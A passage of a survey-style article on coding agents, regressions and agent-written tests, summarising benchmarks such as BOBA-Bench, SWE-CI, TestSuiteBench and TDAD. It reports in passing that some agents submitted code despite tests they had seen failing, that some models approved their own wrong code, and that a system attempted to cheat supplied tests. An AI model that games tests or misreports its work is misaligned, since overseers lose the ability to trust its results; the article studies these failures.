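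No person has yet checked whether the descriptions contain everything the tests require. Three models had to approve the same text for each description, but they could see the tests, which makes a missing requirement harder to notice. While the benchmark was being built, two models failed all 16 attempts on about one description in five, and the researchers kept those descriptions when they found nothing missing.

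Like SWE-bench, the benchmark misses any breakage that its tests don't cover, so the true number of regressions is likely higher than it reports. Passing the tests also doesn't mean that the code is readable or that a user would be happy with it.

All the projects are in Python. The median project had 424 lines of code when its first chain began, so the results may not carry over to a large commercial system. Most of the code predates the models' training, and Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word. However, they did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised.

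### The agents' own tests, and the developers'

The agents ran a test tool before 97% of submissions, but this gave them little information. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and 59% of the silent misses came after a passing run. An agent that has misunderstood a request, or doesn't know about an old behaviour, will usually test the program against its own idea of what it should do.

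Some agents also ignored failing tests and submitted their code anyway. The researchers examined 300 silent misses from five models. In at least 14% of them, the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing.

A less prominent experiment is more encouraging for unit tests. Models started from code that passed the tests for every earlier request and attempted the next one, either with or without the developers' tests for the earlier requests in the project. The tests for the new request were hidden in both versions. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded four to five percentage points more often with the older tests available. They already succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time without them, so the tests removed more than half of the remaining failures. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests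 revealed, rather than from catching regressions. Technical problems spoiled the comparison for the other two models.

This suggests that where a test comes from matters more than whether the agent runs one. The experiment didn't vary how agents write tests, so that question needs separate experiments.

### What a "verification failed" message changes

After each failed request in the main feedback experiment, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed. The agent then got one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models and was clearly above zero for seven of them. Each model had only one attempt per chain with feedback, so the figures for individual models are rough.

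In runs with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repaired mistake, about as often as on code that had never been wrong, and 23% to 31% of the time after an unrepaired one. The repaired mistakes may have been the easier ones, which would make repair look more effective than it was. But the message itself clearly mattered, because starting a new conversation on the same broken code without it did not help.

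The extra round raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because an agent that knows only that something is wrong has to guess what to change. The agents also made 47 to 294 more model calls per chain, on top of a median of 182 to 739 without feedback.

More specific feedback worked better. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their misses after the bare message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 received the bare message repeatedly, the share of misses they fixed rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. An ordinary CI log names the failing test, so a project with good tests already gives agents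 this more specific feedback.

False alarms did little harm. With GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the researchers rejected correct work at random, and in about 98% of cases the code still passed after the needless repair. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points. Rejecting half removed most of the gain from feedback, though completion never fell below the level without feedback. So h in the formula can be low when an agent handles the alarm. But these agents received only a message. An agent that can see a failing test can also edit it, and the experiment did not measure how often that would happen.

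The main obstacle to using this result is that the message came from hidden tests written by people who knew the right answer. Each check cost only about a tenth of a cent and took about 17 seconds, not counting the work of writing and maintaining the tests.

### Models as reviewers

Monperrus proposes having a second agent review the code when no suitable tests exist. The Amazon researchers tested this with the same ten models. For each model, they collected 109 wrong implementations from the chains and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them, and could write and run its own tests.

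The models reviewing the code were right 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved nearly everything, including 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs. Most of the others did so in fewer than 10%.

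The three GPT models also approved their own wrong implementations more often than those by other models (68% to 82%, against 37% to 52%), although nothing in the code identified its author. This is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different model family.

These implementations were hard to review because most had already passed their author's own checks. A reviewer in an ordinary project would also see plenty of obviously bad code and would do better on it. Where a hidden test required something the description left out, no reviewer could have known. But agents tend to catch obvious mistakes without help, so a project that relies on a second agent needs it to be good at finding the remaining ones, and on this evidence it isn't. A single failing test gives the agent more useful information than a reviewer that approves almost everything.

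### SWE-CI: many rounds towards a known target

An earlier benchmark, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026), found even more regressions, in larger and more established projects. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, and the versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. Agents have up to 20 rounds to turn the earlier version into one that passes the later version's tests.

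In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and the code, then writes at most five requirements in plain language. A "programmer" agent implements them from that document. Both agents use the same model. The researchers tested 20 models from eight providers, including the Claude, GPT, GLM, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao families.

The main score is based on how many tests pass after each round. If n(c) is the number of tests that version c passes, c₀ is the starting version and c\* the target, then

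```
a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀))   if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)
a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀)             otherwise
```

If the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, a version that passes 90 scores 0.5, and one that passes 60 scores −0.25. The final score is a weighted average over all the rounds. Later rounds can be given more weight, so that early shortcuts lower the score more if they cause trouble later.

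This score can hide regressions. An agent that fixes 15 tests and breaks 5 gets the same score as one that fixes 10 and breaks none, so Chen and colleagues also report the share of tasks in which no working test broke in any round. That share was below 25% for most models and above 50% for only two, both Claude Opus models. Within each provider, newer models always had higher main scores, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, though for 11 of them each regression tended to affect a smaller part of the test suite. The researchers suspect that the models meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error.

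The architect sees the failing tests in every round, so SWE-CI's agents had more information than the ones in BOBA-Bench, but most still broke something in most tasks. The two benchmarks are hard to compare because SWE-CI uses older models, and its projects are at least three years old with more than 500 stars on GitHub. A task also doesn't count as clean if the agent causes a regression in any of 20 rounds, even if it repairs the regression in the next round. SWE-CI shows that a feedback loop doesn't stop agents from breaking things, but we can't tell from the share of clean tasks how much worse they would do without one.

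### TensorBench: breakage by model version

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, June 2026) looks at single changes, which makes it easier to see whether newer models break less code. Its 199 tasks all concern Scorch, a Python framework for computing with large arrays of numbers, and nearly all involve adding a new feature. Many of the features require changes to shared internal code, where a small mistake can affect many operations.

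Scorch also has a test suite that should catch such mistakes. Its tests generate random inputs, run the operation and usually compare the result with that of PyTorch, a widely used library that does the same calculations. With PyTorch as the test oracle, the expected values don't depend on Scorch's own code or on whoever is changing it.

| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test |
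|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% |

Opus 4.7 broke existing tests much less often than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke existing behaviour more often, so getting better at new features doesn't guarantee fewer regressions. In 19 of GPT-5.5's failures, every test it had written passed but an older test failed, the same pattern as in Cleo.

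These rates are far higher than the one request in 40 in BOBA-Bench. The changes were much larger, with a median of several hundred lines, and the task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite. The table is therefore best read as how often agents break things before anyone runs the tests, which is p in the formula before the agent's own checks lower it. If the agents had been able to run the suite, they would probably have repaired many of the breaks. Yan and Kjolstad used no hidden tests, so the pass rates also depend on tests that each agent wrote for its own feature. The count of broken existing tests is less affected by this, because Scorch's developers wrote those tests. The pass rates also come from a single codebase.

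### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

Agents could also cause later failures by writing code that works but is awkward to change. Patel, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026) by having the same agent attempt the same follow-up task on the developers' original code and on a version partly rewritten by an agent. They took 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages from four existing benchmarks. For each task, they emptied the functions that it would need to change and had an agent fill them in again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the follow-up task.

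The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer follow-up tasks on agent-written code. GLM-4.7 had the largest drop, 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The average drop was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about 4. Each combination ran only once, and one of the benchmarks had only 16 tasks that could be compared across all the models, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

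Standard measures of code complexity did not explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function handles bad input. When it had, the odds that only the original would support the follow-up task were 1.83 times as high. In the shop, for example, the developer's function might report an error when an order total is negative, while the agent's version charges 5 dollars without reporting an error. If no test uses a negative total, both versions pass the suite, and the difference shows up only when a later change relies on the error. However, when Patel and colleagues had a model trace individual failures, it linked only about a fifth of them to such differences, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

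Results on BOBA-Bench are more favourable. Eleven models handled follow-up requests almost as well on their own checked code as on the developers' code, with an average gap of one point and a largest gap of 3.6. The models are newer, which may partly explain the better result. But for each model, the comparison excludes projects in which it never produced a fully correct starting point. This removed 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, presumably the harder ones, where awkward code would do the most damage. On the remaining projects, the models solved more than nine in ten follow-up requests on either version in nearly every case, which leaves little room for a gap.

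## Experiments that change which tests an agent writes or runs

BOBA-Bench let agents test however they liked, and passing their own tests was weak evidence that their code was correct. In other experiments from 2026, researchers told agents to write more tests, no tests, or tests before the code, and then counted how many tasks the agents solved.

### More test files, or fewer

The largest of these experiments is in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-screened issues from 12 Python projects. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives a model a command line and leaves most decisions to the model. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but doesn't specify how or when.

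Six models had already attempted all 500 issues in public runs. GPT-5.2 created a new test file on 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This is weak evidence against writing tests, because the two models differ in many other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest solve rate, 74.4%, and wrote test files on 83.6% of issues.

Chen and colleagues reran four of the models on the same issues with a changed prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none.

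| Model | New instruction | Issues with a new test file | Issues solved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

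The agents mostly complied. GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93.2% of the issues. Gemini 3 Pro started on only 36.8%, but Gemini had already been writing them on most of the others. Kimi stopped writing them on 68.0% of the issues and DeepSeek on 74.6%.

The changes in solved issues range from 0 to 13 out of 500, and none is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, since an agent can get different results when it tries the same issue twice. Each model had only one run per prompt, so we can't tell how much.

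The costs changed more clearly. Providers charge for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without most of its test files, Kimi read about half as many tokens and made 35.4% fewer calls to the model. GPT-5.2 made 5.5% more calls when it had to write tests. The claim that models write tests for almost nothing therefore understates the cost for agents, which also run each test and read the output. This raises W in the formula for what a test is worth.

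These results don't show that the test files were useless. Both models that stopped writing them solved fewer issues, and the 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from 32 fewer to 6 more. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point change in solve rate takes about 1,200 tasks when agents run afresh each time. Two points on SWE-bench Verified is ten issues, roughly the size of DeepSeek's drop. A ten-point benefit would probably have shown up, but a two-point one could easily have gone unnoticed.

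### Tests as scratch work

Chen and colleagues also looked inside the test files that five of the models wrote under the original prompt. GPT-5.2 had written too few to include. The files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. In the shop, the difference looks like this:

```python
print(shipping_cost(50))
assert shipping_cost(50) == 0
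```

On the faulty loyalty version, the first line prints 5 and the program continues, while the second stops the program with an error. An agent repairing the code may learn as much from the first line, because it reads the output and can notice that 5 is wrong. But a file of print statements is nearly useless in a test suite, since it fails only if the program crashes.

Nobody edits the code again after the benchmark's one task, so N in the formula, the number of changes that a test is kept through, also never exceeds one, the change the agent was already making. The experiment can therefore measure whether writing tests helps an agent finish its current task, but not how useful a kept test would be six months later.

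Agents in the "write none" group could still run the project's existing test suite and try things on the command line.

### Banning test runs

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed that option too in *To Run or Not to Run*. They ran three agents on 200 SWE-bench issues with five levels of access to testing, for a total of 3,000 attempts. At the strictest level, the prompt forbade running the project's tests or scripts, and the software the project depends on was missing.

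| Agent | Solved with testing banned | Solved with testing unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

The average gap for the two commercial agents is 1.25 percentage points, which is not significant. The ban cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half. Codex, which ran far fewer tests to begin with, saved at most 14% of its tokens.

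Despite the ban, Claude Code still tried to run tests on 34 of the 200 issues, so Lin and colleagues repeated 100 of its attempts with the test commands blocked. It solved 63 issues, compared with 67 when it could test freely. On 100 issues, a four-point gap could be real or due to chance.

One reason for the small effect is that these agents mostly got a patch right or wrong at the first attempt. More than half of the commercial agents' attempts involved a single edit, with or without testing. Another reason is that the tests missed the remaining mistakes. Among the issues that Claude Code failed under both conditions and tested after editing, it had seen a test pass in 81%. For Codex, the figure was 100%.

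More recent agents have the same problem. *FeatureArc* (2026) follows agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, as they extend a program in stages. Attempts at a stage passed the hidden tests for the new feature 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests were passing at the end, and 47.9% of the time when they were failing. An agent's last test result was therefore hardly better than chance at predicting whether the feature worked.

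Agents also waste test runs by rerunning the same tests without having changed the code. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found such reruns on about 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent. Some agents don't know how to start the project's tests, and others lose part of the output or get stuck repeating the same steps. But these reruns account for at most 5.39% of the cost of a task, so eliminating them would save much less than Claude Code saved under the ban.

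Lin and colleagues conclude that agents should run tests only where the result is likely to be worth the cost. That may be sensible for small bug fixes in popular projects, which models can often solve by reading the code, but it would be a risky rule for a whole codebase. The study reports how many issues the agents solved but does not separately count the existing tests they broke.

### A map from code to tests

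Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD* (Test-Driven Agentic Development), did count broken tests. They start from the premise that running the whole suite is often impractical for an agent working on a large project, and that running only the tests next to the changed file misses faults further away. Engineers have worked for years on choosing which tests to run after a change, usually to save time in CI. TDAD lets the agent use this kind of test selection before it submits its change.

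The tool first reads every Python file and records its functions and classes, the calls between functions, and the imports between files. It then links tests to code, mainly by name, so `test_shipping.py` goes with `shipping.py`. If no name matches exactly, it looks for the closest match and prefers files in nearby folders.

When a file changes, the tool searches for affected tests in four ways and gives each test a score:

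```
score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence
```

| How the test is connected to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Reaches it through one to three other calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Only imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A test that qualifies in several ways keeps its highest score, and the tool selects at most 50 tests by default. The researchers set the numbers by judgement and some later tuning.

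The agent gets only a plain text file that maps each source file to its tests, and instructions to fix the bug, search the file, run the tests it finds and repair any failures. Suppose the shop's checkout adds up the basket and calls `shipping_cost`. Without the map, an agent editing the shipping rule might run only the shipping tests, but the map would also direct it to the checkout tests. The map misses connections that the program makes only while running.

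Alonso and colleagues compared three versions of the same agent on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The first had no help, the second had instructions to write tests before code, and the third had test-first instructions and the map.

| | No help | Test-first instructions | Test-first and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
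| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The headline result is the fall from 6.08% to 1.82%, a reduction of 70%. Alonso and colleagues call the rise to 9.94% the "TDD Prompting Paradox", where TDD stands for test-driven development. Both findings rest on very few issues. The paper lists five with severe breakage, and subtracting them from the totals gives the last row here:

| Existing tests broken | No help | Test-first instructions | Test-first and map |
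|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 | 322 | 4 | 12 |
| astropy-8872 | 80 | 80 | no patch |
| django-13089 | 4 | 352 | no patch |
| django-11532 | no patch | 148 | no patch |
| django-11299 | no patch | 103 | no patch |
| The other 95 issues | 156 | 112 | 143 |

With the map, the agent broke 407 fewer tests than with no help. The first two issues account for 390 of these, and on the second, the agent with the map broke no tests because it submitted no patch. Without these two issues, the failure rates are 1.8% and 1.7%. A patch that fails all 322 tests probably contains one mistake that stops the code from loading, and running almost any of those tests would reveal it.

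The paradox is just as fragile, because the test-first agent broke the fewest tests outside the five issues. That doesn't show that test-first prompting is the best of the three, since leaving out an agent's worst cases makes it look better. But a few very bad results, two of them on issues where the unaided agent submitted no patch, are weak evidence that the instructions do harm.

The share of patches that broke something did not fall either: it was 30% with no help and about a third in the other two groups. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test. That is reasonable, but a project that blocks any change with a failing test would reject both. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also read the result as fewer failing tests but not fewer faulty patches in their survey of 87 records, *Test-Driven Approaches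 to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*.

The researchers suggest that the map made the agent cautious, so it held back risky patches. But the test-first agent submitted almost as few patches without a map. In a second trial, on 25 issues with another model, the agent submitted more patches with the map, 17 instead of 10, and solved eight issues instead of six. Neither group broke any existing tests, so this trial can't show whether the map affects regressions.

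The experiment also had no group that was simply told to run the existing tests before submitting, so we can't tell whether the map helped by picking the right tests or just by reminding the agent that old tests exist. For a small project whose suite runs in seconds, the reminder would be enough.

Both models were small and heavily compressed so that they could run on ordinary computers. Qwen3-Coder 30B, used in the main trial, could hold only 32,000 tokens at a time, and Alonso and colleagues think the long test-first instructions left too little room for code it needed. They ran no significance tests. They name Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as candidates for a repeat, but nobody appears to have published one. The map is a plausible idea that takes few resources to try, but this experiment doesn't establish that it reduces regressions.

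### Test-first prompting on stronger models

Other trials have given more capable models the instruction to write tests first, though mostly on new programs, where there is little old behaviour to break. *TDD inside the agent loop*, from a series by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, compares solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for three small tasks. Some were written with instructions for full test-driven development, which means repeatedly writing one failing test, adding just enough code to pass it, and tidying up. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the solutions without knowing how each was produced.

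The test-driven solutions ranked slightly lower overall, and their mutation scores were no better. In the first round of the medium task, their tests killed 77% and 81% of the mutants, while those of the other two solutions killed 84% and 90%. Producing the test-driven solutions took 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, although many were cheap rereads of the same conversation. The agents never followed the test-driven procedure perfectly. They sometimes didn't write a failing test first, or wrote so much code that the next test passed immediately. One wrote a test that expected a buggy total, which added staff numbers to dollars.

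The sample is very small, and a model judged the quality. But the trial suggests this happened because agents without the instructions planned the whole design first, while the test-driven agents settled on whatever design the first test implied and rarely revised it.

Luu's trial with the Zstd format has far more runs, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol and hidden tests. The test-first agents had a failing test before any substantial code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of 160 by default. But their extra tests tended to cover easy cases. Part of the format splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical, trivial streams, which can't reveal a mix-up between them. Luu quotes one explanation, that a programmer who hasn't yet written the code doesn't know which cases will be hard.

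*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compares agents on the same tasks with and without "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Liang and colleagues extract its results for two test-driven skills with Claude Haiku 4.5. One skill raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6%, a difference of one task in 14, and nearly doubled token use. The other lowered the pass rate from 80% to 70%, a difference of one task in ten, and reduced token use. These differences are too small to show whether the skills raise or lower the pass rate.

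Some results favour test-first work. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents using the model MiniMax M3 built 20 web applications from written requirements. Every test-driven approach produced more accurate applications on average than the same agent without one. The gain depended on the model acting as tester. Qwen3.5 gave unreliable feedback in that role, and the researchers tried replacing it with Claude Sonnet. *TDD-Agent* (2026) makes the case for test-first work on short, self-contained problems, where a model can work out the expected values from the description and revise tests and code together.

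*TDFlow*, a system that works through supplied tests in a fixed sequence of steps, passed 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified when given human-written tests. Its developers found seven attempts to cheat the tests in 800 runs. The supplied tests presumably overlap with the grading tests, so the score measures how well a model can pass tests it can already see. The developers think the main remaining obstacle is writing a good test for the reported problem.

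These results fit together if a test's value depends on whether it gives the agent new information. Developers' tests do, as the older tests in BOBA-Bench did, but an agent usually learns nothing new from tests based on its own reading of the request, whether it writes them before or after the code.

### The suite that stays behind

Willison recommends test-first prompting for two reasons that these trials barely address. Watching a test fail before writing the code confirms that the test exercises the new code, and the finished tests stay in the project to help keep features working as it grows. The Thoughtworks comparison casts some doubt on the first reason, because agents can skip the failing step or see a test fail for the wrong reason without anyone checking.

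Nobody seems to have tested the second directly. It isn't even clear whether agents given the instructions end up with a larger test suite. Luu's test-first agents wrote more tests than the default ones, but on the medium Thoughtworks task the test-driven agents wrote fewer, with 25 to 51 tests compared with 75 and 107 for the others.

A direct experiment on whether agents' own tests prevent regressions would have two groups of agents work through the same long chain of requests on the same project. One group would keep the tests it wrote, and the other would delete them after each request. Researchers would use hidden tests to count the regressions in each group. The agents would have to write assertions, because tests that only print values would not guard against regressions. The closest existing result comes from BOBA-Bench, where agents did better when they had the older tests, but people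 had written those tests.

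## Measurements of the tests that models write

Researchers have measured how many faults agents' own tests detect and how many of those tests are fault-enforcing, meaning that they record a fault as correct behaviour. Whether the tests would prevent regressions over a long series of changes depends partly on both.

### Writing a suite from a specification

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source command-line programs, such as text processors and disk utilities. The agents worked from a detailed specification of each program, typically about 5,600 words long, and could not see the code or run the program.

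To score the suites, the researchers needed mutants that each break one requirement. An ordinary mutation tool changes symbols anywhere in the code, so a mutant may break many things at once or nothing at all. Egashira and colleagues worked backwards from the reference suite, a large set of tests that each program already had:

1. They linked every section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and picked up to six of those tests per section.
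2. For each test, a coding agent edited the program so that it would fail that test and, as far as possible, no other.
3. The researchers ran the reference suite on the results and kept the three best mutants per section. An agent then narrowed the ones that still broke too much.
4. They dropped any mutant that its own test missed, or that more than a fifth of the other tests caught.

An average of 74 mutants per program remained, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. For example, if a shop's specification stated that orders of 50 dollars or more ship free, a mutant might use `>` instead of `>=`, and only a test at exactly 50 dollars would catch it.

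A mutant built around one test could misbehave only on that test's exact input. When the researchers left out their instruction against this, a mutant of the tool hostctl failed only if three domains had the same names as in the test. With the instruction, the mutant dropped all but the first of any three domains, a mistake a programmer might make.

A generated test counts only if it passes on the original program in three separate runs, so a suite can't score well with tests that always fail. The reference suite catches every mutant, so a perfect score is possible.

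| Model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Minutes per suite | Cost per suite | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 37.0 | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 12.4 | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 9.3 | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 8.2 | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 19.0 | $0.14 | 66.8% |
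| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 4.0 | $0.03 | 65.4% |

The last column comes from a separate task, in which the same models wrote each program from its specification. The two leading models' programs passed 92% to 93% of the reference tests, so the models had interpreted most of the requirements correctly. But the test suites they wrote missed about half of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software that they cannot verify.

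The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that many faults would go undetected. The typical reference suite has 679 tests, so a program that passes 92% of them still fails more than 50. A suite that detects about half of such faults would miss 25 or more. The real number would probably be higher, because an agent that has misread a requirement is likely to write the same mistake into its test.

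Even the most expensive suites, which Opus 5 wrote, cost only a cent or two per test, compared with the $1 assumed in the shop example. So the price of writing a test is no longer a good reason to write only a few.

### What the suites missed

One mutant comes from ast-grep, a tool that searches code for patterns. The specification requires its search command to accept several files, but the mutant ignores the second. Opus 5 caught it by writing a test with two files. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file and missed it. Another mutant produces a script for the Zsh shell instead of the Elvish shell. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so it missed the mutant.

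The agents typically test the main functions but skip combinations of inputs, partly because they write too few tests. Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer tests than the reference suite contains, while Sol wrote about 80% fewer. Sol's score rose with more reasoning, from 31.3% at its lowest effort setting to 46.5% at "xhigh", one of its two highest, while the cost per suite rose from $0.45 to $2.40.

An agent might also leave out a test because the program's intended behavior is unclear. Egashira and colleagues checked this by letting Sol run the original program while writing its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could look up any expected value, but its tests still left out important inputs.

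Combining models helped only a little. Opus 5's tests alone caught 54% of the mutants pooled across all programs, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. A more promising approach is for the agent to make its own mutants and check whether its tests catch them. Opus 5 did this unprompted on 33 of the 165 programs, and engineers at Meta use mutants in a similar way to guide test generation.

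The quality of the specification mattered far more than access to the program. When the researchers replaced their own specifications with the official documentation for 30 extensively documented programs, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and its share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%. Most projects have documentation more like this official documentation, so the main results probably overstate what an agent could do from a real project's documents.

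These tests run the whole program on some input and check the output, though, so they are not unit tests. A unit test can call a function directly with a value that is hard to produce from the command line, and an agent writing one can usually read the code. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure what share of faults an agent's unit tests would catch.

Mutation scores also depend heavily on the mutants. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that tests written by seven models from 2025 caught an average of 71% of conventional mutants, but only 40% of mutants that an agent had designed to look like realistic mistakes and pass model-written tests. A score of 55.5% on *TestSuiteBench* is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is not the probability that a suite will catch a given bug.

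### Adding missing tests to an existing project

Agents more often add tests to a project that already has some. *SWE Atlas*, from Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, measures how well they do this with 90 tasks from 11 large codebases. Each task describes untested behaviour, and the agent has to find the relevant code and write tests for it. Some tasks call for unit tests and others for tests of several components together.

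A submission must pass three checks. First, a model checks that the agent has listed its tests accurately. Next, the tests must pass on the existing code, and each must fail after the graders remove the code being tested. Finally, a model compares the tests with a list of required cases that human experts wrote.

Claude Fable 5.1 completed 67% of the tasks, Opus 5 62% and GPT-6 Astra 51%, each with a margin of error of five to six points. The best models scored below 45% when the benchmark came out, so this skill is improving quickly. The most common failure among the earlier models analyzed was a missing test for a case that the experts considered necessary, much like the missing second file in ast-grep.

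Writing more tests did not help on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 wrote the fewest tests and had the best score among the models that used the same basic agent program. The benchmark's tasks require tests of specific behaviours and penalise irrelevant ones, whereas *TestSuiteBench* rewards covering everything.

The middle hurdle is easy in one respect, because removing a feature's code entirely makes almost any test of that feature fail, even one with a weak assertion. The benchmark therefore relies mostly on the expert list to judge quality. The tests must also pass on the code as it stands, so if that code contained a fault, the benchmark would reward a test that expected the faulty behavior.

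### Four kinds of generated test

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) simulated a developer who submits a faulty change, asks a model for tests and accepts whatever it writes. They used 145 past pull requests from the large Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

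The researchers created 60,780 mutants by planting small faults in and around the functions that the pull requests had changed, then ran each project's own tests on them. The existing suites missed 41% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 46% in Qiskit and 84% in pandas. Some of the missed mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test could catch them. But the model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tests that caught mutants the suites had missed, amounting to 17% of all testable mutants in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas.

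These figures understate how well the projects are tested, because the researchers picked pull requests whose new lines the existing tests did not fully cover. Still, they show that human-written test suites in mature projects leave gaps that a small model can fill if it is told what the correct code does.

In the main experiment, Haiku 4.5 did not know. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the difference between them. It never saw the correct version, and it had to write a test that ran the changed lines. The researchers then ran each test on both versions and sorted the results into four classes. The shop's faulty function, which charges 5 dollars for an order of exactly 50, gives an example of each:

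| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak: an order of 20 costs 5 | Fault-enforcing: an order of 50 costs 5 |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing: an order of 50 costs 0 | Invalid: an order of 20 costs 0 |

"Weak" here refers only to the planted fault. The test at 20 is correct and could catch some other mistake later. The shares were as follows:

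| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

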